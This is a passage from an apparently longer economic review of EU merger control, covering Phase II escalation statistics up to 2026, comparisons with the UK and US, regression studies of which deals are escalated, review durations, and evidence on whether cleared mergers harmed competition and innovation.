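| Outcome of Phase II | 1990–99 | 2000–09 | 2010–19 | 2020–24 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance without conditions | 12 | 34 | 16 | 3 | 65 |
| Clearance with remedies | 34 | 57 | 43 | 17 | 151 |
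| Prohibition | 11 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 33 |
| Withdrawal by the companies | 11 | 24 | 9 | 12 | 56 |

The totals add up to 305, one more than the number of investigations opened. They need not match, because the Commission counts each event in the year it happens and does not follow deals from start to finish. An investigation that is still running has no outcome yet, and one that the Commission hands to a national authority partway through appears under referrals instead. A deal can also produce two outcomes, for instance if a court annuls the first decision and the Commission has to take another. Some double counting must have occurred, because outcomes outnumber investigations even though at least one investigation was still open when the table closed at the end of May 2025. It concerned Liberty Media's purchase of Dorna Sports, the company behind the MotoGP motorcycle championship.

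Counting outcomes deal by deal avoids the problem. Cornerstone Research traced 45 deals notified in 2015–19 into Phase II. The Commission cleared 6 of them outright, cleared 22 with remedies, and blocked 6. The companies withdrew another 6, and 5 were still pending in January 2020.

The 33 prohibitions are a low estimate of how many deals Phase II stops, because companies that expect a prohibition can abandon the deal first and avoid a published decision against them. Adding the 56 withdrawals gives 89 deals, or 0.9% of those notified. This is a high estimate, because a deal can also fall apart during a long investigation for ordinary commercial reasons.

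Clearances without conditions fell from 27% of Phase II outcomes in 2000–09 to 9% in 2020–24, while withdrawals rose from 19% to 34%. Officials may have become better at choosing which deals to investigate, so that fewer harmless ones reach Phase II. They may equally have become harder to persuade during an investigation. The latest period had only 35 outcomes, so different results in three or four cases would have changed the 2020–24 percentages considerably.

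### Bringing the series up to 2025 and 2026

Companies notified the Commission of 384 deals in 2025. The Commission's annual report gives a total of 325 decisions, 88% of which followed the simplified procedure. Two other sources cite the report but give different totals. Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 324, and MLex's *EU Commission cleared 370 corporate deals in 2025* (2026) gives 370.

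The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), published alongside the annual report, shows that the Commission adopted 370 decisions, of which 325 were simplified. That gives the expected share of 88%, whereas 88% of 325 would be only 286. The annual report evidently printed the number of simplified decisions as the total, and Cleary Gottlieb gives 324. MLex has the correct total but describes all 370 decisions as clearances. If the total includes decisions to open Phase II, there were slightly fewer than 370 clearances.

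Kirkland & Ellis' *2026 EU Antitrust, FSR and FDI Update* (2026) puts the simplified procedure at about 85% of cases in 2025, while the Commission puts it at 88%. The figures differ because the first divides the 325 simplified cases by the 384 deals notified and the second divides them by the 370 decisions.

According to the staff document, the Commission opened Phase II four times in 2025:

- Mars's purchase of Kellanova, in branded food;
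- Universal Music Group's purchase of Downtown, in recorded music;
- MMG's purchase of Anglo American's nickel business;
- the plan by Terminal Investment Limited and Hutchison Ports to take joint control of a container terminal in Barcelona.

All four Phase II openings in 2025 came after May, since the running table lists none for the first five months. The Phase II share for the year was 1.0%, or about 7% excluding simplified cases. Adding the rest of the year to the long series gives 9,870 notifications and 308 Phase II openings by the end of 2025, a share of 3.1%.

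Kirkland & Ellis counted two Phase II decisions in 2025, on Liberty Media's purchase of Dorna and Mars's purchase of Kellanova. The Commission cleared both without conditions and without sending a statement of objections. Three Phase II investigations were still open at the end of December. The Commission intervened much more often in Phase I, where it cleared nine deals with remedies and companies withdrew five. Cleary Gottlieb's statement that there were no withdrawals in 2025 is true only of Phase II.

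The European Commission opened three Phase II investigations in 2026, according to its list of investigations and its later merger announcements, which run to late November.

| Deal | Markets of concern | Opening of Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| UPM and Sappi (joint venture) | Paper for magazines, books and other printing | 28 April 2026 |
| Saipem and Subsea 7 (merger) | Offshore engineering and construction | July 2026 |
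| XXXLutz and Porta (acquisition) | Furniture retail and purchasing | October 2026 |

The April date comes from *EU challenges paper deal over fears of market dominance and reduced quality* (The Brussels Times, 2026), and the July opening from *EC launches detailed investigation into Saipem Subsea 7 merger* (Mishra, 2026). The furniture case is the most recent. *EU investigates furniture industry merger in Central Europe* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives February 2027 as the latest expected date for a decision. If companies filed at about the recent average of 382 deals a year, three openings in eleven months would put the Phase II share just under 1%, close to the shares in 2024 and 2025.

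Several much better-known deals of 2026 are not among the Phase II openings of 2025 or 2026, so the Commission must have dealt with them in Phase I. It cleared Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, Kimberly-Clark's purchase of Kenvue and the merger of the coating makers AkzoNobel and Axalta, all with remedies. It cleared UniCredit's purchase of Commerzbank without conditions. A deal's size and fame are evidently poor guides to whether it will be in the 1% that go to Phase II.

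### The United Kingdom, the United States and the foreign subsidy rules

Authorities in the United Kingdom and the United States also investigate only a few deals in depth, but each starts from a different pool. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looks at many mergers informally, including some that it finds itself, and formally investigates only a small part of them. According to its *Annual merger investigation outcomes* (2026), the CMA considered 881 mergers in 2025, investigated 39 at Phase 1 and took 4 of those to Phase 2, which is 10% of formal investigations or 0.5% of all mergers considered. The 10% is best compared with the EU's 7% for deals outside the simplified procedure, since the CMA has already set aside the easy cases. It has also been falling, from 10 of 56 in 2023 to 5 of 38 in 2024. In the United States, the nearest equivalent to opening Phase II is a "second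 request", a demand for much more information from the companies. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that opposes heavier filing requirements, calculated that an average of 2.7% of notified deals received one in fiscal years 2004 to 2024. The EU's Phase II share for the calendar years 2004 to 2024 was close to that, at 2.4%, even though the American agencies received about five times as many filings in 2024. They challenged 34 of the 2,031 deals notified in fiscal 2024, or 1.7%. The law firm Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* found American merger investigations near record lows in 2025, with five lawsuits filed against deals.

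The Commission runs a similar, newer review under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which requires companies to notify large deals if they have received enough money from governments outside the EU. Kirkland & Ellis reported that by early 2026 companies had notified 213 deals and the Commission had investigated two in depth, or 0.9%. This review has no simplified procedure yet, so every filer goes through the ordinary process even though so few deals are investigated in depth. Kirkland & Ellis described the notification thresholds as intentionally broad, which would by itself explain much of the low share.

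### Deals that the counts miss

Each row in the table records what the Commission decided, which can differ from what happened to the deal. In June 2025 the Commission cleared UniCredit's bid for Banco BPM, another Italian bank, on condition that UniCredit sell 209 branches. According to the Commission's annual report, UniCredit then dropped the bid because of separate conditions set by the Italian government. The case remains in the statistics as a Phase I clearance with remedies. The counts also treat a joint venture with no European sales and a merger of two national banks as one case each. They don't include prices after a clearance, so they cannot show whether a low Phase II share reflects good screening.

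Other deals enter or leave the denominator before they are notified. Since 2004 companies have been able to ask, before filing, for a different authority to take their case. By May 2025 the European Commission had passed 214 whole deals down to national authorities, none of which appear among the 9,647 notifications. It had also accepted 445 deals that would otherwise have gone to several national authorities, and these generally do appear. If companies abandon or redesign a deal during pre-notification, after officials have reacted badly to a draft, the counts omit the original version. Talks on a difficult deal can last for many months, so a fair number of the most doubtful proposals may end at this stage.

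ICLE pointed out that agencies cannot observe deals that companies never propose, and argued that the cost of filing discourages small and harmless mergers in particular. Agencies also cannot observe the harmful mergers that lawyers talked their clients out of, which would count as a success for the system. Suppose that each year ten pairs of rival companies consider a merger that would raise prices. If the authority has a reputation for strictness, eight pairs may give up, and the authority investigates the two that file in-depth. If it has a reputation for leniency, all ten may file, and it may investigate two and clear the rest without an in-depth investigation. Both authorities would report two in-depth investigations, although the lenient one let eight harmful mergers go ahead.

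## Statistical studies of which deals are escalated and how long reviews take

The official counts show what share of deals reach Phase II, but not what those deals have in common. To find out, several groups of economists recorded the features of each deal in the Commission's published decisions as numbers and ran regressions to see which features were associated with a long investigation or an intervention. Others have measured how long companies waited.

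### Market share, concentration and entry barriers

*An Econometric Analysis of the European Commission's Merger Decisions* (Bergman, Jakobsson and Razo, 2003) was the first statistical study of which EU mergers are escalated. It applied a logit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to 96 mergers to estimate the chance of a Phase II investigation and the chance of a prohibition. Both rose with the companies' market shares, and both were higher when the Commission found high entry barriers (obstacles that keep new suppliers out) or thought that firms could easily collude after the merger. The nationality of the companies and the identity of the commissioner had no significant effect, but with so few cases the model would have detected only a fairly large bias.

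*25 Years of European Merger Control* (Duso, Affeldt and Szücs, 2020) uses a much larger dataset of 5,109 decisions from 1990 to 2014. This is nearly all the Commission's decisions in those years, apart from referrals to national authorities and deals withdrawn in Phase I. Because one merger can affect many markets (six on average, 245 at most), the paper also splits the decisions into 30,995 separate markets. The Commission intervened in 7% of the mergers and found a competition concern in 11% of the markets.

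This study defines "intervention" as remedies in either phase, prohibitions, and withdrawals during Phase II. The definition includes deals cleared with remedies in Phase I but excludes those cleared unconditionally after a full Phase II investigation. The estimates therefore show which deals worried officials enough to act, and these only partly overlap with the deals they investigated in depth.

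Duso and his co-authors used a linear probability model and a causal forest. The linear model assumes that each feature adds a fixed number of percentage points to the chance of a concern, whatever the other features are. The causal forest drops that assumption. It sorts the markets into small groups that are similar in industry, year, type of deal and so on, then compares the markets in each group that have a given feature with those that lack it. It repeats this 12,000 times on random parts of the data and combines the results.

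| Feature of the market | Points added to the chance of a concern, linear model | Same, causal forest |
|---|---|---|
| Combined share above 50% | 23 | 12.5 |
| Concentration index above 2,000 after a rise of more than 150 | 10 | 6 |
| Entry barriers | 32 | about 30 |
| Risk that the merger shuts out rivals | 18 | about 20 |

These effects are large compared with an average of 11%. In the linear model, a market with all of the first three features is 65 points more likely to raise a concern than a similar market with none of them. The causal forest's estimates for market share and concentration are roughly half as large, because their effects depend heavily on other features of the market and the merger. A high share matters more in a concentrated market, and concentration matters more where entry is hard. A high share also added over ten points more in mergers that affected very many markets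 than in those that affected only a few. It made no difference whether officials had defined the market as national, European or worldwide.

The concentration measure is crude because many decisions give no market shares for the other firms. In those cases, Duso and colleagues treated the rest of the market as a single competitor, which by itself puts the index at 5,000 or more. The test in such markets therefore depends entirely on the rise of 150, the same figure that the Commission uses in the simplified procedure. The results hardly changed when they assumed many tiny competitors instead.

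For whole mergers, the study found that a high concentration index raised the chance of an intervention by about 9 percentage points, but a combined market share above 50% showed no effect. This is probably because the regression also controls for the proportion of markets in which officials had already found a concern. If a high share leads officials to find concerns, and those concerns lead to intervention, then controlling for concerns hides the influence of the share. The result therefore doesn't show that officials ignore market share.

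### The change around 2004

Until 2004 the Commission could prohibit a merger only if it created or strengthened a dominant position, and a high market share was the usual evidence of dominance. The present test, whether a merger would significantly impede effective competition, does not require dominance. As one would expect, market share has mattered less under it. For an otherwise average merger, a share above 50% added about 30 percentage points to the chance of a concern until the early 2000s and less after that. In concentrated markets the effect fell from 31 points in 1990 to 20 in 2014, and in less concentrated ones it fell from about 20 to about 10. The effects of entry barriers and of the risk to rivals stayed the same for 25 years.

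The new test may not be the whole explanation. In 2002 the EU courts annulled three of the Commission's prohibitions, partly because of weak economic analysis, which gave officials good reason to rely less on market shares. The rulings and the new test came too close together for a regression to separate their effects.

Other researchers have compared the two periods by fitting a model to the Commission's decisions before the reform and using it to predict its decisions on later deals. If the model predicts more challenges than there were, officials have become more lenient towards similar deals. Duso and colleagues describe one such study, by the economist Anh Mai, of 341 mergers between competitors from 1990 to 2012. Mai found that the reform lowered the chance of a challenge by between 8 and 16 percentage points. Mini, in *EU Merger Policy after the 2004 Reform*, found that the Commission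 still challenged nearly all mergers that led to a monopoly or something close to it, and almost none in very unconcentrated markets. It challenged fewer of those in between, where the sorting of deals depends most on judgement.

In *Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?*, Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick examined more than 5,000 mergers and found that the Commission did not intervene more often or more extensively when the companies came from outside the EU. Critics have often accused it of using merger control against foreign companies, particularly American ones. An older study by Duso, Neven and Röller, covering 167 mergers, did find that the political and institutional environment influenced decisions. On the narrower question of nationality, the first study deserves more weight because its sample is much larger.

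### Limits of the regressions

Nearly all the features in these studies come from the Commission's own decisions. Duso and colleagues acknowledge that the data reflect officials' subjective views and possible mistakes, and they do not claim to have measured causes. For example, an official who already suspects that a merger will do harm has to look into entry barriers and write about them, while an official who is about to clear a deal may never mention them. Some of the 30-point effect for entry barriers could arise because officials record barriers in the markets that already worry them. Information on competitors is also missing for 56% of the markets, mainly in deals that the Commission cleared in Phase I.

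A few studies used data from sources other than the merger decisions. Bradford and colleagues calculated concentration from the sales of whole industries across Europe. It still predicted intervention, although such broad figures are a poor guide to concentration in a market such as ship paint in Spain. Duso, Gugler and Szücs used stock-market and company data available before each decision to describe 368 mergers. Before 2004, a full merger was more likely to face intervention than a partial one, but after 2004 it was less likely. Deals between companies in unrelated businesses had a higher risk of intervention in both periods. This less stable pattern suggests that the larger study's consistent results partly reflect the way officials write decisions.

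Companies also choose which deals to propose. Suppose lawyers advise against any merger with a combined market share above 60% unless the companies have an unusually strong defence, such as a powerful new competitor. The Commission would then see only the high-share deals with the strongest defences and would clear many of them. The regression would show a modest effect of market share, much smaller than the true effect on an ordinary deal with the same share.

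The linear model accounts for less than half of the variation in whether officials found a concern, even when it includes all these features, the industry and the year. A formula built from these numbers could help sort deals, but its results would often differ from the officials' findings, and the regressions cannot show which would be right.

### Machine readings of the decisions

For *Analysing EC Merger Decisions*, Muhamedrahimov and Tuffin (2021) used software to read almost 100,000 pages covering 7,823 cases from 1990 to 2020. About 4% of these cases went to Phase II. Both researchers worked for Compass Lexecon, an economics consultancy that has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises companies on mergers.

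The consultants found that Phase I decisions, leaving out simplified cases, had grown from about 10 pages in the early 2000s to about 35, and Phase II decisions from about 50 pages to about 250. The software also counted references to different kinds of evidence in each decision, and replies from customers and competitors came up most often. References to market shares levelled off even as decisions got longer, while references to the companies' internal documents, rare before 2010, became common. References to economic analysis rose after 2010 and then fell again, which the consultants could not explain.

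By the Commission's own table, the proportion of all cases that it blocked or attached conditions to fell from 6.9% in 2000–09 to 3.1% in 2020–24. Its decisions have become longer as this proportion has fallen. When Muhamedrahimov and Tuffin did their study, the proportion had been roughly constant since 2000, and they concluded from this that policy had not become stricter.

A second machine reading, by Duso, Bernhardt and Piechucka (2024), one of whom works at the Commission, reached similar conclusions. *The Evolution of Theories of Harm in EU Merger Control* covered 6,897 cases from 1995 to 2022 and analysed the text of the 2,953 that were not simplified. It found that officials now more often examine several possible kinds of harm in the same case. Concerns that a merger will shut out rivals have become standard in Phase II, and concerns about innovation and digital markets have spread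 since the mid-2010s. Market shares still appear in almost every decision. The study covers only decisions published in English and may miss deals that companies withdrew, some of which the Commission might well have blocked. Counting words can also mislead, because officials may discuss a piece of evidence at length without giving it much weight.

### How long reviews took from 1999 to 2008

Heim, Hüschelrath and Laitenberger (2015), in *The Duration of the EC Merger Control Process*, measured the time from filing to decision in 2,953 Phase I cases and 92 Phase II cases. They left out withdrawn deals and a few extreme ones, including Oracle's purchase of PeopleSoft, which spent 246 working days in Phase II. Only a handful of Phase I decisions came after the normal limit.

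In Phase I, the length depended mostly on the type of case. A decision with remedies took about nine working days longer than an ordinary clearance, and a simplified one about a day and a half less. In Phase II, these factors made a measurable difference:

- each additional market that officials had to examine added about a third of a day;
- a prohibition took almost nine days longer than other decisions;
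- a summer or Christmas break in the middle added nearly eight days;
- an earlier investigation in the same industry within the past two years saved almost seven days;
- each extra day in Phase I saved about half a day in Phase II.

The number of other cases officials were handling made no clear difference in Phase II. The last two items on the list suggest that officials need less time to finish when they have already studied the industry or collected the data.

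The average Phase II investigation lasted 80 working days before the 2004 reform and 92 after it. Holding other features constant, Heim and colleagues estimate that the reform added about 21 days to investigations of deals notified by European companies. It added only about 7 days for companies from outside Europe, possibly because the Commission had begun to cooperate more closely with foreign authorities. Some increase was built into the reform, which allowed more time for remedies and agreed extensions.

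Heim and colleagues then estimated how long the review of a newly filed deal would take on average under the old and new rules, given the chance that the deal would follow each route through the system.

| Route | Working days before the reform | Chance | Working days after | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified procedure | 21.3 | 31% | 22.2 | 58% |
| Ordinary Phase I clearance | 21.9 | 60% | 24.2 | 36% |
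| Phase I with remedies | 30.0 | 5% | 34.1 | 4% |
| Phase II, including Phase I | 104.9 | 4% | 120.7 | 2% |
| All deals | 25.4 | | 25.3 | |

Reviews became slower on every route, but the average length stayed the same because more deals took the shorter routes. Heim and colleagues concluded that the reform had not made the Commission less efficient, and that officials were using a slightly longer Phase I to settle some cases that would once have gone to Phase II. The unchanged average only partly supports this conclusion. The simplified procedure began in 2000, so the "before" period includes more than a year and a half when no deal could use it, and some of the shift to shorter routes would have happened without the 2004 reform. Their model also left out market shares, so companies may simply have been filing easier deals. For the few companies that still went to Phase II, the review was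 about three weeks longer.

### Waiting times today

The formal part of Phase II cases, from filing to decision, has continued to lengthen, from around 25 weeks in the mid-2000s to more than 30 by the late 2010s, according to Muhamedrahimov and Tuffin. They attribute part of the increase to suspensions. The Commission stopped the clock in 17% of Phase II cases in 2005–09, 50% in 2010–14 and 60% in 2015–19. Those cases were suspended about one and a half times each on average.

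None of these figures include the time before filing. The law firm Dechert does include it, counting from the day the companies announce the deal. The table compares Dechert's averages for 2025 with the legal limits, which have been converted into months.

| | Legal limit after filing | Average from announcement to decision | Of which before filing | Of which after filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I with remedies (9 cases) | 1.6 months (7 weeks) | 11.9 months | about 10 months | about 2 months |
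| Phase II (2 cases) | 4.1 to 5.7 months (18 to 25 weeks), after 1.2 to 1.6 months of Phase I | 15.5 months | 8.4 months | 7.1 months |

A deal that needed remedies in Phase I therefore took about 52 weeks in total, although the legal limit for that phase is seven. A deal that went to Phase II took about 67 weeks, although the limit for Phase II itself is 18 to 25. Most of the gap comes from pre-notification, which has no deadline. Companies that settled in Phase I spent longer in pre-notification than those that went to Phase II, so settling saved less than four months on average.

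The Commission is not responsible for all of this time. Dechert's figures include the time companies spend preparing their drafts, collecting data and filing in other countries, but they exclude any talks before the announcement.

Suspensions explain much of the remaining delay in Phase II. Both 2025 cases ended without remedies, and the companies agreed to extra time in only one. With a standard Phase I, the limits would have been 23 weeks for one case and at most 27 for the other, but the two took about 31 weeks on average. The Commission stopped the clock in both. *Fast or slow lane?*, a review of merger timetables by the law firm A&O Shearman, found that the Commission did the same in every Phase II review opened or concluded in 2025. Authorities often use this power when companies have missed a deadline for supplying information. It is harder to say who is to blame for a missed deadline,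 since the company may have been slow or the request may have been enormous.

Heim and colleagues cite a study by Peter Ormosi, who found signs that companies with problematic mergers used suspensions in Phase I to gain time to work out remedies and avoid Phase II. He found no link between suspensions in Phase II and the chance of a prohibition.

Averages from so few cases vary widely. In 2024 the Phase II average was 22.5 months, but it drops to 18.2 without Korean Air's purchase of Asiana, which took 39.5 months. Dechert's *DAMITT Q1 2026* gives 14.1 months for the single Phase II case that ended in the first quarter of 2026, close to the average of about 14.5 months for 2017 to 2020. These figures do not show a steady trend. There is somewhat better evidence that Phase I reviews with remedies are taking longer, since their 2025 average was about 20% above that of 2019 to 2024. However,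 Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* counted only two such clearances in the first half of 2026.

When the Commission clears a deal on condition that the companies sell a business, it may forbid them to complete the deal until it has approved the buyer. In Phase I cases with this condition between 2019 and 2025, approval came 5.3 months after clearance on average. Merger contracts also normally set a date after which either side can walk away, and a long review can force the companies to postpone it. A&O Shearman reported that Anglo American and the mining company MMG had to move that date back by seven months because of the EU review.

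These findings concern a small minority of deals. Dechert's averages for 2025 cover 11 deals, and most others went through the simplified procedure, where timing is far more predictable.

The CMA, the British competition authority, has tried to shorten pre-notification, which has no legal time limit. According to A&O Shearman, it set itself a target of 40 working days in 2025, down from an average of 65. The target is not legally binding, and the CMA has said it can meet the target only if the companies cooperate.

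## Whether the screen lets harmful deals through

Most companies get clearance within weeks, and some of their deals may be harmful. The Phase II share, 3.2% over the whole period and nearer 1% today, does not show how many harmful deals get through. It could be low because officials are good at spotting harmful deals, because they let too many through, or because the rules are so clear that companies never propose the worst ones.

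Merger control can produce false clearances, in which officials let a harmful deal through, and false alarms, in which they delay, alter or block a harmless one. Budzinski (2013) and other economists call false clearances type II errors and false alarms type I errors. These economists do not all count the same cases, so their estimates are hard to compare directly.

### Two screens with the same Phase II share

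Suppose companies notify 1,000 deals, of which 20 would harm customers. Two authorities each send 20 deals to Phase II, where both always reach the right answer. They differ only in how well they choose which deals to send.

| | Sharp screen | Blunt screen |
|---|---|---|
| Deals sent to Phase II | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful deals among them | 16 | 4 |
| Harmless deals delayed | 4 | 16 |
| Harmful deals cleared in Phase I | 4 | 16 |

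Both authorities report sending 2% of deals to Phase II, but the second lets through four times as many harmful deals as the first. Even the second authority's screen is far better than chance, since 20 deals picked at random would include a harmful one less than half the time.

An outsider could tell these two screens apart by their Phase II outcomes, because the first authority intervenes in 80% of its Phase II cases and the second in 20%. The Commission looks like the first on this measure, since 79% of its Phase II outcomes up to May 2025 were remedies, prohibitions or withdrawals. But these outcomes only show how many harmless deals were sent to Phase II, not how many harmful ones never got there. If 100 of the 1,000 deals were harmful and officials again sent 20 to Phase II, 16 of them harmful, they would still intervene in 80% of their Phase II cases, while 84 harmful deals went through.

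Deterrence can make a good system look bad on the same measure. If lawyers talk their clients out of 18 of the 20 harmful deals before filing, only two are filed. Officials who still send 20 deals to Phase II will find at least 18 of them harmless. That looks like poor judgement, even though at most two harmful deals can go ahead.

Researchers could test a screen by taking a random sample of cleared deals and studying what happened to prices. In the example, each authority clears 980 deals in Phase I. A sample of 50 would contain on average 0.2 harmful deals under the sharp screen and 0.8 under the blunt one, so researchers would usually find none or one. When harm is rare, they need hundreds of deals to learn much, and a close study of prices in even one market takes months. Most of the research therefore relies on cruder measures that are available for many deals, such as share prices,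 company accounts and patents.

### When a full review is worth its cost

Escalating a deal to Phase II pays if

*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the deal is harmful, *H* is the harm that a full review would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost of the review and its delay. Dividing by *H* gives the lowest probability at which officials should escalate, *C*/*H*.

The probability of harm that justifies a Phase II investigation depends on how much harm the deal could do, so no single cut-off is right for all deals. Suppose an investigation costs the companies and the authority €10 million, and the delay costs another €10 million in postponed savings. If the deal could cost customers €400 million, officials should escalate it when the probability of harm is above 5%. If it could cost them only €50 million, the threshold is 40%.

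*H* covers only the harm that Phase II would prevent and Phase I would not. If officials in Phase II would recognise a harmful deal only half the time, *H* falls from €400 million to €200 million and the threshold doubles to 10%. If the companies would offer an adequate remedy in Phase I, *H* is close to zero, and the review should end there even if the deal as proposed would certainly be harmful. *C* should include the risk that officials block a harmless deal.

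Under the Merger Regulation, officials must open Phase II if serious doubts remain, regardless of the burden of delay. The "serious doubts" test is loose enough, though, that they can probably consider how much harm the deal might do.

### What rivals' share prices suggest

Rivals usually gain from a merger that raises prices and lose from one that makes the merging firms more efficient, so an economist can try to infer the effect on customers from the rivals' share prices. If the rivals' shares rise on news of the merger, investors probably expect higher prices, and if they fall, investors probably expect tougher competition. Tomaso Duso, who has used this method in several studies, explains in an article for the economics site VoxEU that the merging firms' own shares do not distinguish between the two kinds of merger, because those firms can gain from either.

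Researchers first estimate how a rival's shares normally move with the stock market. If the market's movement on the day of the news would normally raise the shares by 1%, but they rise by 3%, the extra 2% is the "abnormal return". The researchers add up each rival's abnormal returns over the days around the news, then average the totals across the rivals, giving more weight to larger firms.

*The Political Economy of European Merger Control* (Duso, Neven and Röller, 2007) used rivals' share prices to assess the Commission's decisions on 167 EU mergers from 1990 to 2002. It classed a merger as harmful if rivals' share prices rose and harmless if they fell. It counted a false clearance when the Commission cleared a harmful merger without conditions, and a false alarm when the Commission blocked a harmless one or required remedies. By this measure, the Commission cleared 56% of the harmful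 mergers and intervened in 42% of the harmless ones, according to *Early Settlement and Errors in Merger Control* (Garrod and Lyons, 2011).

These rates do not apply to notified deals in general, because about half of the sample had gone to Phase II. The Commission cleared 56% of the harmful mergers, so it intervened in 44% of them, almost the same as the 42% for harmless mergers. Intervening in 43% of cases at random would have done about as well. Either the Commission could hardly tell harmful mergers from harmless ones, or share prices are a poor measure of harm. The regressions on the Commission's decisions make the second explanation more likely, because they show that officials respond quite consistently to high concentration and entry barriers, which economists have good reason to link with harm.

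Duso and colleagues also found that procedure, market definition, and the companies' country and industry helped to predict the errors, while lobbying, which they measured by how much the companies stood to gain, did not. These findings are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because if share prices were pure noise, any factor that made intervention more likely would also appear to cause false alarms.

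A later study, *An Empirical Assessment of the 2004 EU Merger Policy Reform* (Duso, Gugler and Szücs, 2010), refined the method and applied it to 326 mergers from 1990 to 2007. The three economists dated the news of each merger from the first rumours in the business press, measured share price movements from 50 trading days before that date to 5 days after, and corrected for what investors already expected the Commission to do. The overall frequency of errors did not change significantly after the 2004 reform, but there were more false alarms and fewer false clearances. In Phase II, however, false clearances increased, and the economists concluded that the Commission had become too lenient there.

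Several objections apply to both studies. Garrod and Lyons list some of them:

- rivals' shares may rise because investors think the rivals are the next takeover targets;
- a large rival may earn so little in the affected market that its shares barely move;
- investors would have to judge within days a question that takes the Commission weeks.

The method can also give the wrong answer when a company buys a supplier and cuts off its rivals' supplies. The rivals' share prices fall, as they would if the merger made the company more efficient, but customers lose too. Duso, Gugler and Szücs accept many of these criticisms. They identified rivals from the Commission's decisions, which should reduce the number of irrelevant firms included, and got similar results when they left out mergers that were not purely between competitors.

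Share prices can also show whether an intervention worked. If it restored competition, rivals' shares should lose roughly as much value on the day of the decision as they gained when the merger became public. In the VoxEU article, Duso reports that this happened with prohibitions but, on average, not with remedies. Remedies worked better when the competition problem was mild and when the Commission accepted them in Phase I. This is some support for settling simple cases early, although Duso still thought the Commission had erred mainly by letting harmful mergers through.

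### Deals that companies never propose

Economists have also tried to measure how far enforcement deters companies from proposing harmful deals. Earlier research tested whether enforcement changes the number of mergers or the share that are between competitors, but neither measure shows whether the deterred deals would have been harmful. Duso and colleagues instead estimated whether the Commission's past decisions affected the chance that a newly proposed merger was harmful, again judging harm by rivals' share prices. Before the 2004 reform, both prohibitions and Phase I remedies lowered that chance. After the reform, prohibitions no longer had this effect, but withdrawn or aborted deals did, probably because the Commission now prohibited very few deals, while more companies abandoned deals they expected it to prohibit.

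If these results are right, prohibitions and withdrawals have protected customers in many more markets than the counts suggest. However, the results depend on share prices, and they may instead arise because an industry has few harmful mergers left to propose after a prohibition. The size of the effect remains very uncertain.

### What happened after clearance

Investors can be wrong about a merger, so a better test is how companies behaved afterwards. Stiebale and Szücs (2019), in *Mergers and Market Power*, studied the rivals of merging firms. They identified the rivals from the Commission's decisions, which define markets much more narrowly than industry statistics do. They estimated each rival's markup, the ratio of its price to the cost of making one more unit, and compared it with those of a control group of similar firms.

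Stiebale and Szücs found that after a merger, the markups of the merging firms' rivals rose relative to the control group, most of all in concentrated markets, while the rivals' sales and investment fell. This fits weaker competition, since a firm that raises its prices sells less. If the mergers had mainly made the merging firms more efficient, their rivals would have been under pressure to lower their markups. The main weakness is that the results depend on a model of how firms produce, which was needed to estimate markups because company accounts contain neither prices nor the cost of an extra unit.

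On 4 September 2026 the European Commission published a larger study by the same two economists, covering almost 4,000 mergers that it had authorised since 1990. The economists linked the merging firms and their rivals to patent records and company accounts, then compared them with matched firms in the years before and after each merger. Suppose the merging firms' patents fell from 100 to 90 while those of the matched firms rose from 100 to 110. The merging firms would then have 18% fewer patents than if theirs had grown at the same rate as the matched firms', although their own count fell by only 10%.

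*Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation* (Barbini and Renié, 2026), an article for the European consumer organisation BEUC, reports an estimated average drop in patents of about 18% over the five years after a merger, for merging firms and rivals alike. Each patent was weighted by how often later ones cite it. Markups and profits rose by about 3% to 5% in both groups. Lower costs could explain higher markups at the merging firms, but not easily at their rivals.

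Stiebale and Szücs concluded that "merger enforcement has likely not been too strict over the past decades" and that, if anything, the evidence suggested it had been too lenient. Their wording is rightly more cautious than BEUC's headline, because showing that lenient control *caused* the loss of innovation would also require knowing which deals a stricter authority would have stopped and what would have happened to those companies without the merger.

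The study does not estimate false clearances or false alarms. It averages over all authorised mergers, some of which may have increased innovation. Because the average includes deals that the Commission cleared after Phase II or with remedies, it could reflect a poor first screen, poor in-depth investigations, weak remedies or a mixture of these. The data exclude blocked and deterred deals.

A few bad deals could explain the 18% average fall in patents if the study gave more weight to firms with very many patents. If every firm counts equally, they could not, because no firm can lose more than all its patents. Nearly one firm in five would have to stop patenting completely, or many more would have to cut back. In that case, either mergers are harmful much more often than the system's designers assumed, or the comparison reflects something besides the mergers. If the harm is that widespread,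 sending twice as many deals to Phase II could hardly prevent it, because almost all deals would still stay in Phase I.

The timing of mergers is one possible explanation for the fall in patents. A company may look for a partner because its own research is producing less, in which case its patents would have fallen without the merger. Matching merged companies with similar unmerged ones helps only if the decline already shows in the patent records or accounts. A merged company may also stop filing duplicate patents without losing any ideas, but that would not explain the fall among rivals.

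The findings fit with other research. Haucap and Stiebale reviewed the literature for the Commission in 2023 and reported that the vast majority of after-the-fact studies found large negative effects on innovation. Stiebale worked on all three of these publications, so they are not fully independent, but the review covers the work of many other economists.

### Errors in early settlements

The remedies companies offer in Phase I can be too weak or too strict. Garrod and Lyons used a model of how companies bargain to try to find out which error is more common.

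In the model, the companies know how much of the target the buyer can keep without harming competition. Officials have to estimate that amount from a few weeks of evidence. The companies make one offer, and officials accept it if the buyer would keep no more than they estimated. Otherwise the case goes to Phase II, where officials learn the true amount and the companies bear the cost of the delay.

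Suppose the buyer can safely keep 70% of the target's assets, and the officials' estimate of that share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 90%. The table shows the most profitable offer in the simplest version of the model, in which each part of the target is equally profitable.

| Cost of delay, as a share of the profit from the whole target | Share the buyer asks to keep | Chance of going to Phase II | If officials accept |
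|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 62.5% | Remedy too weak |
| 20% | 70% | 50% | Remedy correct |
| 40% | 60% | 25% | Remedy too strict |

Companies that would lose little from a delay can bluff and hope that officials underestimate the problem, while those that would lose a lot give up more than they should have to. The outcome depends on how much delay hurts the companies relative to how uncertain the officials are. If officials could estimate the safe share precisely, a bluff would almost never work.

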